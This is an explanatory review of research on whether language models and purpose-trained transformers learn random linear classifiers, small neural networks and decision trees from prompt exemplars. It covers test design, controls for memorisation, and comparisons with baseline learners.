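# In-context learning of linear classifiers, small neural networks and decision trees from examples

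## What it means to learn a hidden function from examples

In-context learning is a language model's ability to adapt to a task using material in its prompt, without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. For example, if a user types three French words with their English translations and then a fourth French word, the model will usually translate the fourth. The ability became widely known with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). That paper left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks "from scratch" when it is used or only recognises tasks from its training. In the French example, the translation has to come largely from training, since the three word pairs don't give the meaning of the fourth word.

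Random functions offer a cleaner test of whether a model learns from the examples in its prompt. An experimenter draws a function at random, computes its outputs on a few inputs, and puts those input-output pairs in the prompt, followed by a new input. No web page discusses this function, so a model that predicts its outputs well over many such trials must be using the pairs. Much of the work uses linear classifiers, small neural networks and decision trees. All of these can be fitted with standard algorithms, so researchers can ask whether a model runs a learning algorithm on the examples and, if so, which one.

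### The prompt and the definition

Each pair in the prompt is an exemplar, the new input is the query, and the function behind the exemplars is the hidden function (a hidden classifier, if its outputs are class labels). An input consists of d numbers, or features, and d is the dimension of the problem. With k exemplars and a query q, the prompt P has the form

P = (x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, xₖ, f(xₖ), q)

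and the model has to output f(q).

The usual definition of success comes from Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. It starts from a function class, a family of functions that differ only in the values of their parameters, such as all linear classifiers in 16 dimensions. It also needs a probability distribution over the functions in the class and another over inputs. To make one prompt, the experimenter draws f from the first distribution and k + 1 inputs from the second, the last of them serving as the query. A model M learns the class in context up to error ε if its average loss over such prompts is at most ε:

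E[ ℓ(M(P), f(q)) ] ≤ ε

Here ℓ is the loss, which measures how far a prediction is from the true output. Garg and colleagues use the squared difference for numerical outputs. For class labels, the natural loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so ε is the error rate, and guessing by coin toss between two equally common labels gives an error rate of 0.5. *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation* (2025) states the classification version slightly more generally, treating each task as a joint probability distribution over inputs and labels. The same input can then have different labels on different draws, as happens with noisy data.

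A claim such as "this model can learn linear functions in context" is incomplete without specifying the two distributions. A model might meet the definition for inputs scattered around zero but not for inputs ten times as large. The claim also depends on k, the number of exemplars, so most studies report a learning curve that plots error against k. Because ε is an error averaged over functions, a model can meet the definition while failing badly on a small share of the class.

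The definition concerns only the model's behaviour. Garg and colleagues point out that learning a class in context is a property of the model, regardless of how it was trained. The formula also doesn't restrict how the model reaches its predictions. A low ε can therefore rule out some explanations, but identifying the algorithm the model uses takes further evidence.

### The function classes

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold t:

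f(x) = class A if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d > t, otherwise class B

A linear classifier's decision boundary, the surface on which the answer changes, is a straight line in two dimensions and a plane or its equivalent in more. Garg and colleagues left out the threshold and used the weighted sum of the inputs as the output, in 20 dimensions. Each noiseless numerical output gives one exact equation for the weights, so 20 exemplars are normally enough to solve for all of them. A class label shows only which side of the boundary a point is on, so no finite number of labels determines the weights exactly.

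The second class consists of two-layer ReLU networks, which are small neural networks with r hidden units:

f(x) = α₁ max(0, w₁·x) + α₂ max(0, w₂·x) + … + α_r max(0, w_r·x)

Each wᵢ is now a vector of weights, and wᵢ·x is the sum of the features weighted by wᵢ. A hidden unit outputs this sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Garg and colleagues use 100 hidden units and 20 features, so each function has 2,100 parameters. The output is again a number, and applying a threshold to it gives a classifier whose boundary is made of flat pieces joined at angles.

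A decision tree tests one feature at a time. In Garg and colleagues' version, each of the 15 internal nodes checks whether one randomly chosen feature, out of 20, is positive. The input goes right if it is and left if not, and after four checks it reaches one of 16 leaves, which holds the output (a label, in classification). Each input is tested on at most four distinct features, so two inputs can differ widely in the others and still get the same output.

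### Baseline learners

Researchers judge a model's predictions against baseline learners, standard methods that they fit to the same exemplars.

Least squares chooses the weights of a linear function to minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual outputs. If X is the matrix of example inputs and y the list of outputs, the solution is w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. With fewer examples than dimensions, many weight vectors fit perfectly, and the usual convention is to choose the shortest. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) treats both least squares and a variant called ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights. The ridge solution is w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

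Logistic regression, the counterpart for labels, turns a weighted sum s into the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) that the input belongs to the first class. It picks the weights and threshold that make the observed labels most probable.

Nearest neighbour gives the query the same output as the closest example. It fits no parameters, and its only assumption is that nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs.

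Greedy tree learning builds a decision tree from the top down. At each node it tries the available cuts on each feature, keeps the one that leaves the outputs in the two resulting groups most uniform, and repeats the procedure inside each group. It never revises an earlier cut, so it can miss a better tree whose first cut looks unpromising.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel is a formula that takes two inputs and gives how strongly their outputs should correlate, which determines how smooth the functions are and over what distance they vary. Conditioning on the exemplars gives a best prediction at the query and a measure of its uncertainty. If the hidden functions come from that Gaussian process, the prediction is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other predictor has a lower expected error. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*,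 Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) use the Gaussian process's error as a lower bound on the error of language models, and the error of nearest neighbour as a rough upper bound for a model that only looks up the closest number in its prompt.

### Four exemplars and a query

Suppose the hidden rule is "Baz if x1 + 2*x2 is above 100, else Rud", with label names that carry no hint about the task. The prompt contains four exemplars: (10, 20) is Rud, (80, 30) is Baz, (30, 60) is Baz and (70, 10) is Rud. For the query (95, 5), the sum is 105, so the correct output is Baz.

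All of the rules below agree with the four exemplars. They disagree about the query.

| Rule or learner | Rule it applies | Output at (95, 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden rule | Baz if x1 + 2*x2 is above 100 | Baz |
| Another line that fits | Baz if x1 + x2 is above 85 | Baz |
| Nearest neighbour | Copy the label of (70, 10), about 25 units away | Rud |
| Greedy tree learning | Baz if x2 is above 25 | Rud |
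| Least squares, labels coded as +1 and −1 | Baz if x1 + 2.75*x2 is above 130 | Rud |
| Logistic regression, very weak penalty on large weights | Baz if x1 + 2*x2 is above about 115 | Rud |

In the last row, logistic regression finds the right weights, 1 and 2, but still gets the query wrong. With those weights, any threshold from 90 up to just under 140 separates the exemplars, and the query's sum falls inside that range. A model that answers Rud makes the same mistake as every baseline in the table, while one that correctly answers Baz may have guessed. One query is therefore almost no evidence of how well a model learns, so experimenters average over many functions and queries and fit the baselines to the same exemplars.

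More than one function fits the examples, and whatever leads a learner to choose one over another is its inductive bias. A greedy tree learner favours splits on a single feature, while nearest neighbour gives a point the label of the examples closest to it. Every learner needs such a bias to make predictions, and how well it predicts depends on whether the bias suits the functions it encounters. If the distribution over functions is known, so is the ideal bias. The Bayes-optimal predictor weights each function that fits the examples by its probability and chooses the label with the greater total weight.

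Underdetermined prompts are also useful to an investigator. When exemplars fix the answer, every competent algorithm gives the same output and nobody can tell which one produced it. Akyürek and colleagues therefore built linear regression problems in which valid learning rules give different predictions, then checked which rule a transformer's outputs matched. (A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current language models.)

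Language models have measurable biases. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 models 16 exemplars that two rules explained equally well, for instance positive film reviews under one label and negative restaurant reviews under the other. When tested on cases where the rules gave different answers, such as positive restaurant reviews, the models strongly favoured sentiment over topic. For numerical functions, Akata and colleagues found that the predictions of the newer Qwen-3 models were most probable under a Gaussian process with a kernel for rough functions. This result is partly an artefact, since the same test also assigned a smooth Gaussian process's own predictions to the rough kernel. After a correction for this, the models' predictions still fitted best with functions that vary over short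 distances.

### Recall, recognition and learning

A model can produce a correct output in several ways. The simplest is recall, answering from facts, datasets or tasks stored in its weights. Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Learning vs Retrieval*, give the example of a prompt that pairs years with the Earth's population and labels both. If the model's weights already store the population figures, it can answer with little help from the pairs. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, use "memorization" broadly, to include drawing on training text that is merely similar to the prompt and answer in its word statistics.

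Task recognition makes some use of the exemplars, but only to find out which familiar task the prompt contains. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, define it by a condition on the model's output probabilities:

p(y | q, pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ)) = p(y | q, the inputs xᵢ, the labels yᵢ)

On the right-hand side, the model has the inputs and the labels but doesn't know which label goes with which input. A set of film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment classification, and the model can then apply what it already knows, even if the prompt labels a glowing review "negative". In task learning, by contrast, the model learns a new mapping from the input-label pairs. In the Baz and Rud prompt, a model can use recognition to work out that it should output one of two words, but it needs the pairings to choose between them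 better than chance.

Pan and colleagues separated task recognition from task learning in experiments on GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models. When the labels were random, the models could only recognize the task, and their accuracy was above chance but stayed roughly flat as models and prompts grew. When arbitrary symbols replaced the label words, the models had to learn the mapping from inputs to labels, and accuracy rose with both model size and prompt length. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) traced the two abilities to largely separate internal components of open models such as Llama 3 8B.

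The distinction is not clean. As Pan and colleagues concede, a model that handles arbitrary symbols may be mapping them back onto a concept it already had, which would be an advanced form of recognition. In *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2024) developed this concern into the hypothesis that models combine known tasks into new ones. They reasoned that a general learning algorithm should work whether an experimenter scrambles the labels or the input text. LLaMA 2 70B averaged above 80% with altered labels but fell to chance or below with altered inputs, where logistic regression still learned something. However, logistic regression only narrowly beat random guessing (an F1 score of around 50%, against 41%), and Nafar and colleagues report that newer models did learn well under similar conditions.

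Nafar and colleagues describe a spectrum between retrieving stored knowledge and learning from exemplars, and their experiment on used-car prices supports this view. The models predicted better when the prompt called the features "Mileage" and "City fuel Economy" than when it called them "Feature 1" and "Feature 2". But even with the anonymous names, models given exemplars predicted better than models given the real names and no exemplars, so stored knowledge and the exemplars each contributed. Researchers use random functions with meaningless labels to remove most of the contribution from stored knowledge.

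### Two kinds of model, two questions

Experiments on hidden functions use two kinds of model, which researchers have often conflated. A purpose-trained transformer learns only from prompts made from random functions. Garg and colleagues trained such models from scratch. A pretrained language model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, and receives hidden functions only in its prompts.

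Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, explain why results from models trained specifically for in-context learning do not automatically transfer to ordinary language models. Purpose-training optimises a model directly for in-context learning on the same narrow family of tasks that the test will use. It also assumes that every sequence consists of input-output pairs followed by a query, a fixed structure that ordinary text lacks. Garg and colleagues also fed each input in as a vector, while an ordinary language model has to read "95" as text.

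Experiments with purpose-trained models therefore test whether a transformer trained by ordinary methods can become a learner for a given class of functions. Their success does not show that training on text produces the same ability. When a language model fails, the cause may be its training text or its handling of digits rather than its architecture. There is also a theoretical reason to expect language models to rely mainly on recognizing tasks already present in their training text. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) proves that if the training text is a mixture of underlying tasks, then under mild assumptions a model can pick up those tasks efficiently from a prompt, and that in this setting the examples serve more to identify the task than to teach it.

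A model trained specifically to learn from examples in its prompt can still rely on recognising functions from its training. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that if the training prompts come from a fixed list of functions, the optimal strategy for the training objective is to treat every new prompt as one of the functions on the list. The paper studies kernel regression, a simpler method than a transformer, on linear problems with 16 training tasks. As the training data grew, the method first learned the average task, then approximated a solution that also worked on new tasks, and finally memorised the 16 training tasks.

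## Designing a test that recall cannot pass

A model can do well on a prompt with exemplars without using how they pair inputs with outputs. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found this on 26 datasets of ordinary text tasks, such as sentiment analysis, hate speech detection and question answering. The researchers tested six language models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3's 175 billion, usually with 16 exemplars per prompt. Some prompts had the correct labels, and in others the researchers replaced every label with one chosen at random from the possible labels.

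Random labels lowered the performance of nearly all the models by 0 to 5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks. Models generally still did better with randomly labeled exemplars than with none. When every label was wrong, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the benefit of exemplars on multiple-choice tasks but lost nearly 10 points in classification.

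Other parts of the prompt mattered more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most of the conditions Min and colleagues tried. Under the usual method, in which the model predicts the label from the input, replacing the labels with random English words lowered performance by 5 to 16 points. Dropping the input-label format removed most or all of the benefit of the exemplars. So the exemplars helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which labels were possible and how to lay out an answer.

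The Stanford AI Lab has published a Bayesian account of such results, in which the prompt helps a model locate a concept it acquired in training. This is task recognition, which can work even when the labels are random. Min and colleagues accept that their results suggest the models did not learn new tasks, if learning is defined as task learning. They also warn that models might use the labels more in synthetic tasks, where the inputs contain less to recognise.

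### Ordinary, flipped and unrelated labels

The simplest way to separate stored knowledge from learning is to change the labels. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared three setups on seven text tasks, usually with 16 exemplars per class. The table shows how each setup labels a positive film review, and what two imaginary models would score against the true labels.

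| Setup | Label on the review | Model that uses only the meaning of the labels | Model that follows the exemplars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Positive | High | High |
| Flipped | Negative | High | Close to 0% |
| Semantically unrelated | Foo | About 50% | High |

With flipped labels, a low score is therefore evidence of learning. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped. If the model had followed the flipped exemplars as reliably as it had applied the ordinary labels, its accuracy would have fallen to about 10%, so the old associations still influenced some of its answers. Small models hardly changed their answers, and the accuracy of the GPT-3 models fell no lower than chance. This fits the results of Min and colleagues, whose largest model was GPT-3.

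A model can fail the flipped test and still be able to learn. Lu and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with Flan-PaLM, versions further trained to follow instructions. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31% under flipped labels, while no Flan-PaLM model fell clearly below guessing. With Foo and Bar as labels, however, the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points. The instruction training had apparently improved learning from exemplars but also strengthened the associations that compete with it. Unrelated labels remove that competition, so they are better for measuring learning alone. On one sentiment dataset, the mid-sized model text-curie-001 did up to 74 points better with unrelated labels than with flipped ones.

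With unrelated labels, the largest models lost little accuracy, while the small ones lost a lot. The smaller models in OpenAI's Codex family scored near chance on two of the harder tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and detecting hate speech, while the largest scored above 80%.

This is good evidence that large models use the pairings, though it shows only a modest amount of learning. Pan and colleagues' concern about arbitrary symbols applies here, because the inputs are still film reviews. A model may only have to learn whether Foo stands for praise or complaint, and one clear exemplar would be enough for that. When Lu and colleagues replaced every word of the inputs with another word from the prompt, the accuracy of even their largest models fell to chance on almost all the datasets.

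A test that recall cannot pass needs inputs as meaningless as the labels and a rule with many possible versions. Numerical inputs labeled by a hidden function meet both requirements. Lu and colleagues built such a test from random linear classifiers, and the largest Codex model they tested did better than guessing.

### Building a task generator

A task generator is a program that draws a hidden function, computes its outputs and writes the prompt. Lu and colleagues published theirs in full. It is a useful starting point, partly because some of its choices leave shortcuts open. It draws a weight vector a and a point p, and sets the threshold to t = a·p, the weighted sum at that point. It then draws k exemplars with a·x above t, k with a·x at or below t, and a query. Every coordinate is a whole number between 1 and 1,000.

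The generator first has to sample new parameters for each prompt, so that the model can't carry an answer over from another one. The distribution also matters. Lu and colleagues appear to draw the weights the same way as the points, which would make all the weights positive. Larger features then always push towards the same class, and a model can do well by adding up the features without learning any individual weight. In 16 dimensions, an equal-weight rule with a well-placed threshold would agree with such a classifier on nearly nine queries in ten. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) avoids this shortcut by drawing weights from a normal distribution centred on zero, so that about half are negative.

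Random parameters also guard against a model recalling a well-known formula. Nafar and colleagues criticise an earlier regression test for using published benchmark functions and other functions that a simple expression can closely approximate. One of their examples is y = 10x + sin(5πx) + cos(6πx), which a model can approximate as 10x.

The generator should draw each input feature independently, because if features are correlated, one can stand in for the rest. In the graduate admissions data that Nafar and colleagues used, every pair of features had a correlation above 0.80, so a model could predict well from grades without the two test scores. The generator should also reject repeated points, because a model can answer a query that already appears among the exemplars by copying its label.

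The queries, like the exemplars, then need equal numbers of each class, or a model can score above 50% by always naming the more common one. Lu and colleagues balanced only the exemplars. Their threshold comes from a random point p, so for some classifiers nearly all possible queries lie on one side. Averaged over classifiers, always naming the more common class would be right on 75% of queries. Their largest Codex model scored lower than that in 16 dimensions, at 19 points above guessing. The exemplars contain hints about which class is more common, since the rarer class tends to have more extreme numbers.

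Garnelo and Czarnecki use symmetry to balance the classes. Their inputs range from −1 to 1 and the threshold is always zero, so each class covers half of the input space whatever the weights, but the model no longer has to learn a threshold. A generator can keep the threshold unknown by centring the inputs on a different point in each prompt and putting the boundary through that point. With either method, the query's class should be independent of the labels already in the prompt. If the generator made the numbers of Foos and Bars equal, including the query, a model could find the answer by counting the labels.

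Label names can bring back the associations that the numbers removed. Lu and colleagues tried digits, letters and fruit names as well as Foo and Bar, and the largest Codex model did about equally well with most of them. For smaller models and other label sets, the choice can matter a lot. In *On the relationship between the choice of representation and in-context learning*, Marinescu, Cho and Oermann (2025) used a search procedure to find label sets for a sentiment task, ranging from "biomedical, malware, cloudy" to "fear, angry, happy", and tested them on three Llama 3 models. With three classes and no examples, accuracy ranged from 33% (chance) to 87% depending on the label set. Adding examples generally raised accuracy but mostly preserved the ranking of the label sets.

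A single accuracy figure therefore mixes the starting point set by the names with what the model learns from the exemplars. The usual remedy is to randomize which side of the boundary gets which name in each prompt. A model with only a bias toward the word Foo then scores 50%. Plotting a learning curve also helps, because a bias toward one name wouldn't make accuracy rise with more exemplars.

The generator also has to turn numbers into text. Neutral feature names such as x1 and x2 keep the model from using what it learned in training about mileage or blood pressure. Writing every number with the same number of digits keeps the model from inferring a number's size from its length. Layout still affects accuracy. When Lu and colleagues tried six simple templates for presenting inputs and labels, average accuracy on their text tasks ranged from 77.9% to 87.7%. A comparison between two models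 or two dimensions should therefore use the same template throughout.

The order of the exemplars can contain a pattern. In Lu and colleagues' published procedure, a point above the threshold always comes before one below it, so the labels alternate. A model that continues the alternation will give every query the label for "above". This scores only 50% on balanced queries, so the shortcut would hide learning rather than be mistaken for it. Nafar and colleagues saw a similar effect when they sorted exemplars by output. The average prediction rose with ascending outputs and fell with descending ones, and accuracy suffered most with 100 exemplars. Shuffling the exemplars separately for each prompt removes the pattern.

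The test needs both new queries and new hidden functions. If a researcher tries ten wordings of the prompt and reports the best, some of that wording's accuracy will be luck with those queries. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the wording on one set of hidden functions and measuring accuracy on another. The number of queries also limits what a test can detect. Lu and colleagues used 100 per condition, which gives a standard error of 5 points when accuracy is near 50%, so a model with a true accuracy of 55% would be hard to tell from one that guesses. With 1,000 queries, the standard error is about 1.6 points.

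Finally, the researcher fits baseline learners to the same exemplars. Logistic regression shows how much the exemplars allow a learner to infer, while weak baselines show how far a shortcut would go. For a linear task these would include the majority class, nearest neighbour and the equal-weight sum. Lu and colleagues compared their models with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. They used a version that can draw curved boundaries, although a straight one would have suited the task better. Garnelo and Czarnecki put accuracy on a scale set by two baselines:

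score = (accuracy − majority-class accuracy) / (best baseline's accuracy − majority-class accuracy)

A score of 0 means the model did no better than always guessing the most common class, and 1 means it matched the best baseline. The scale doesn't work when no baseline beats guessing the most common class, so Garnelo and Czarnecki dropped four such datasets from their study.

Another control, shuffling the labels among the exemplars, can catch errors in the generator. Shuffling removes the usable information about the hidden function from the prompt, so accuracy on balanced queries must fall to 50%. Accuracy reliably above 50% means the answer is leaking some other way.

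### Checking for recall

Many researchers have tested language models on real tables of data, where the main danger is that the table was in the model's training data. *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and colleagues, 2024) introduced four tests for this. Two gave the model either the opening rows of a data file or some rows from the middle, and asked for the next row word for word. The other two asked for only the first piece of the next row, or for one highly distinctive value missing from a row. A model can't work out random measurements by reasoning, so consistent success means it memorised them. GPT-4 could reproduce the whole of two classic teaching datasets, iris (measurements of flowers) and wine (chemical analyses).

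Recall can greatly increase a model's measured accuracy. Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-4 the value of the NASDAQ stock index on 20 consecutive days and asked for the next day's. For 2020, before the model's training data ended, its typical error was 0.07%. For 2022 it was 1.30%, slightly worse than the 1.20% from repeating the previous day's value. The difference was smaller on classification tables. Slightly altering the numbers and rewriting the feature names lowered the average accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by 6 points on datasets they had memorised, but did not lower it on datasets that were new to them.

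Reciting a table word for word nearly proves that a model has memorised it, but a model may also have memorised a table that nobody manages to extract from it. Garnelo and Czarnecki therefore looked for memory in the model's predictions. They removed every row of one class from the exemplars, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to label the removed rows, and scored its answers against the original labels. For example, if the prompt contains only two of the three species in the iris dataset, a learner that relies on the exemplars has to assign every flower of the third species to one of the other two, so it scores zero. All eight of the study's baseline learners scored zero. Claude Opus 4.6 recovered the original labels almost perfectly for iris and a breast cancer dataset, and to a large extent for wine and a banknote dataset.

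Garnelo and Czarnecki conclude that the model had memorised these four datasets, and they excluded them from their main analysis. Their evidence does not fully support this conclusion, because their standard instruction explained the codes for class 0 and class 1. A model given exemplars of class 1 only, then a batch of very different rows, could label the batch class 0 because of that difference, without having seen the data before. This would work best when the classes are far apart, as they largely are in iris and the breast cancer data. For iris and wine, GPT-4's word-for-word reproductions make memorisation the more likely explanation, since these datasets are plainly common in training text. The probe is still a useful filter, because wrongly excluding a dataset does little harm to an experiment.

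Nafar and colleagues compared real and anonymous feature names on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 70B, using data on used cars, graduate admissions and medical insurance costs. In another condition, they kept the real names but replaced the outputs in the exemplars with random numbers. This gave the worst predictions, and they got worse still as the number of exemplars rose from 10 to 100, so the models were clearly using the outputs. In the experiments by Min and colleagues, random labels had little effect on tasks the models could already do.

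The advantage of real feature names also depended on the number of exemplars. It was large with 10 and almost gone with 100. Misleading names, such as "Married" for a column that recorded smoking, gave about the same results as anonymous ones.

Removing the names may not be enough, though. Nafar and colleagues noticed that adding anonymous features improved the models' predictions by amounts that didn't match how informative the features were. This pattern was absent from the admissions data, which describe Indian students and are probably the rarest of the three datasets in training text. Nafar and colleagues suspect that the models recognised the datasets from the numbers alone. The evidence is circumstantial, since a model might also weight features oddly for reasons unrelated to memory, but generating new numbers for the test avoids this uncertainty.

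Even an invented problem can resemble one in a model's training data. *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff, 2026) tested three Claude models on finding the highest point of an unknown function. The models proposed inputs and received the function's value at each. The paper used five functions that are standard in optimisation research, each in a plain and a disguised form. The disguise shuffled the order of the inputs, reversed some at random, raised each to a random power between 0.5 and 2, and rescaled and shifted the output.

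The best of the three, Claude Opus 5, found the exact optimum of the plain five-dimensional Ackley function, but on the disguised version it stopped on average 0.35 short of the maximum value. The gap for a Gaussian process optimiser barely changed, from 3.41 to 3.48, so the disguise itself had not made the problem much harder. The models' written reasoning suggests that recall caused the difference. They often named the function at some stage, and on the plain versions their results then improved by several orders of magnitude. They could also have found the plain Ackley optimum without recognising the function, because it lies at the exact centre of the search region, an obvious place to try.

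The disguise did not remove recognition completely. The models could still recall something of the shape of Branin, a two-dimensional function with three well-documented optima, and Opus 5 did about equally well on it with and without the disguise. But recall can't account for everything, since Opus 5 still came much closer to the optimum of the disguised Ackley function than the Gaussian process method did.

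### Recognising the class

Random parameters can prevent a model from recalling the hidden function. With 16 weights, each a whole number from 1 to 1,000, there are 10⁴⁸ possible weight vectors, far too many for any training text to cover. But random parameters don't hide the function class. Training text contains many linear classifiers, scikit-learn tutorials and tables of points with two labels, so a model may well recognise the class from the prompt's layout and favour a linear boundary before using any labels.

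This is compatible with learning the particular function, because recognition and learning answer separate parts of the problem. Write E for the exemplars, C for a function class and f for a function in it. An ideal Bayesian learner would predict the label y of the query q as follows:

p(y | q, E) = Σ_C p(C | E) ∫ p(y | q, f) p(f | C, E) df

The term p(C | E) represents recognition, the probability of each function class given the prompt. The term p(f | C, E) is the probability of each function within that class, and the learner finds the weights by estimating it. Even if the model assigns probability 1 to linear classifiers from the start, it still needs the labels to estimate the second term. Similarly, a statistician fitting a logistic regression assumes a linear boundary in advance, then estimates the weights from the data.

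A model that recognizes a task as linear classification still needs the labels in the prompt to identify the particular classifier. There are about 4.3 billion ways to give 32 points one of two labels each. If the points lie in a plane, with no three on a line, a straight boundary can produce only 994 of these labellings. Knowing that the rule is linear excludes almost all the possibilities, but only the labels in the prompt can determine which of the 994 is correct. In 16 dimensions, a linear boundary can produce about 2.7 billion of the labellings, so knowing that the rule is linear excludes only about a third of them, and nearly all the information about the hidden classifier has to come from the examples.

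The argument requires a class with many members that label the queries differently. If the class has only two members, such as "praise is Foo" and "praise is Bar", a model that recognises the class only has to choose between them. Success at labelling film reviews with unrelated labels therefore shows little learning.

To test how much a model depends on a familiar class, an experimenter can use Hu and colleagues' method of stretching each feature by a random power. This bends a linear boundary into a less familiar shape without changing the labels. A greedy decision tree is a good comparison because its cuts depend mainly on the order of each feature's values, which stretching preserves. If the model's accuracy falls sharply while the tree's stays steady, the model was probably relying on a straight boundary.

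## Transformers trained on purpose to learn random functions

Researchers can use a task generator for training as well as testing. It supplies unlimited new hidden functions, so they can train a transformer solely to learn from examples. Garg and colleagues trained a separate transformer for each of four function classes: linear functions, linear functions in which most weights are zero, decision trees and small neural networks.

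### The training procedure

The model has the same design as GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. This version has 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. Each input vector fills one position in the sequence, and its output, padded with zeros to the same length, fills the next. At each input, the model predicts the corresponding output using only that input and the earlier pairs.

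One prompt therefore supplies many learning problems. Write Pⁱ for the first i pairs followed by the next input, xᵢ₊₁. Training adjusts the model's weights θ to minimise the average squared error over all these prefixes:

E[ (1/(k+1)) Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ (M_θ(Pⁱ) − f(xᵢ₊₁))² ]

For linear functions in 20 dimensions, a full prompt has 41 input-output pairs, which trains the model to predict from anywhere between 0 and 40 examples. Training ran for 500,000 steps with 64 new prompts per step, each with its own hidden function, for a total of 32 million functions. This took about seven hours on a single consumer graphics card.

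Garg and colleagues started training on easier problems. At first, only five of the 20 features were non-zero and each prompt had 11 pairs. They added one feature and two pairs every 2,000 steps, so the problems reached full size after 30,000 steps. Without this curriculum, the error stayed flat for a long time before falling sharply, and the flat period tended to be longer in higher dimensions. In 50 dimensions, the error barely moved in 500,000 steps without the curriculum but came close to the optimum with it. In 20 dimensions, the curriculum mainly shortened training, since the final models were about equally accurate with or without it.

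Because the loss is squared error, training pushes the model towards the Bayes-optimal predictor for the chosen distribution of functions. For any prefix, this predictor averages f(xᵢ₊₁) over all the functions that fit the pairs, weighted by their probability. For noiseless linear functions with normally distributed weights, this average equals the least-squares prediction that uses the shortest weight vector. Training on such functions therefore pushes the model towards least squares, even though the formula is never provided.

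### Results for each class

The errors below are on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1.

| Function class (20 features) | Exemplars | Transformer | Baseline learners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 20 | 0.02 | Least squares: 0 |
| Linear | 40 | 0.0006 | Least squares: 0 |
| Sparse linear, 3 non-zero weights | 10 | 0.09 | Lasso: 0.08 |
| Decision trees of depth 4 | 100 | 0.12 | Greedy tree learning: 0.80; XGBoost: 0.62 |
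| The same trees, baselines given only signs | 100 | 0.12 | Greedy tree learning: 0.50; XGBoost: 0.31 |
| ReLU networks with 100 hidden units | 100 | 0.17 | Network trained with Adam: 0.17 |

With k exemplars in d = 20 dimensions, the expected error of least squares is 1 − k/d, which falls linearly from 1 with no exemplars to zero with 20. The transformer's error stayed close to this line, while averaging the outputs of the nearest exemplars did far worse. Garg and colleagues also measured how the prediction changed when they moved the query slightly. The change was almost exactly what the true weights would produce or, with fewer than 20 exemplars, what the part of the weights determined by the exemplars would produce. The model therefore behaved as if it had estimated a weight vector and applied it to the query.

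When only 3 of the 20 weights are non-zero, a method that exploits this has a large advantage. By the formula above, least squares would have an expected error of 0.5 with 10 exemplars, but the transformer's error was 0.09. Lasso, which adds a penalty to least squares that pushes many weights to exactly zero, reached 0.08. With five exemplars the transformer was slightly ahead, at 0.58 against 0.62, though the researchers had tuned Lasso's penalty for 10. Changing the training functions had thus produced a different learning rule with the same architecture and training procedure.

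With 100 exemplars of a random neural network, the transformer matched a network of the right size that Garg and colleagues fitted to the same exemplars with Adam, a common form of gradient descent. This result is weaker than it sounds because random networks of this kind are close to linear. Half of a ReLU unit's average squared output comes from a linear function of its input, and another 1/π, or 32%, comes from a constant. The best linear function with a constant added would therefore have an error of about 0.18, and the transformer and the fitted network both had an error of 0.17. A hundred exemplars are far too few to determine 2,100 parameters, so neither learner can have recovered much of the target network's detail. The same transformer also learned linear functions, which it had not been trained on, with an error of 0.05 after 50 exemplars and 0.01 after 100.

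### Knowing the trees in advance

The transformer beat both standard methods by a wide margin on decision trees. XGBoost, the stronger of the two, adds up the predictions of many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Garg and colleagues tuned both methods on this task, so bad settings don't explain the gap.

Much of the gap between XGBoost and the transformer comes from the transformer's prior training. Every cut in these trees is at zero. The transformer could learn this from millions of training trees, whereas XGBoost has to estimate where the cuts are from 100 examples. When Garg and colleagues removed this disadvantage by replacing each feature with its sign, XGBoost's error halved, so the disadvantage accounts for about three fifths of the gap.

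A learner specialized for these trees could also exploit the leaf values. Each leaf holds a random number and the outputs have no noise, so two exemplars with exactly the same output almost certainly reached the same leaf. With 100 exemplars and 16 leaves, each leaf receives about six exemplars, and those six must have the same signs on the features tested along the path to it. The learner could therefore recover most of the tree by grouping equal outputs. Standard tree learners only look for splits that reduce the spread of the outputs. Nobody has shown that the transformer groups equal outputs, but doing so would have reduced its training loss. This method would fail with class labels, because many leaves would share a label.

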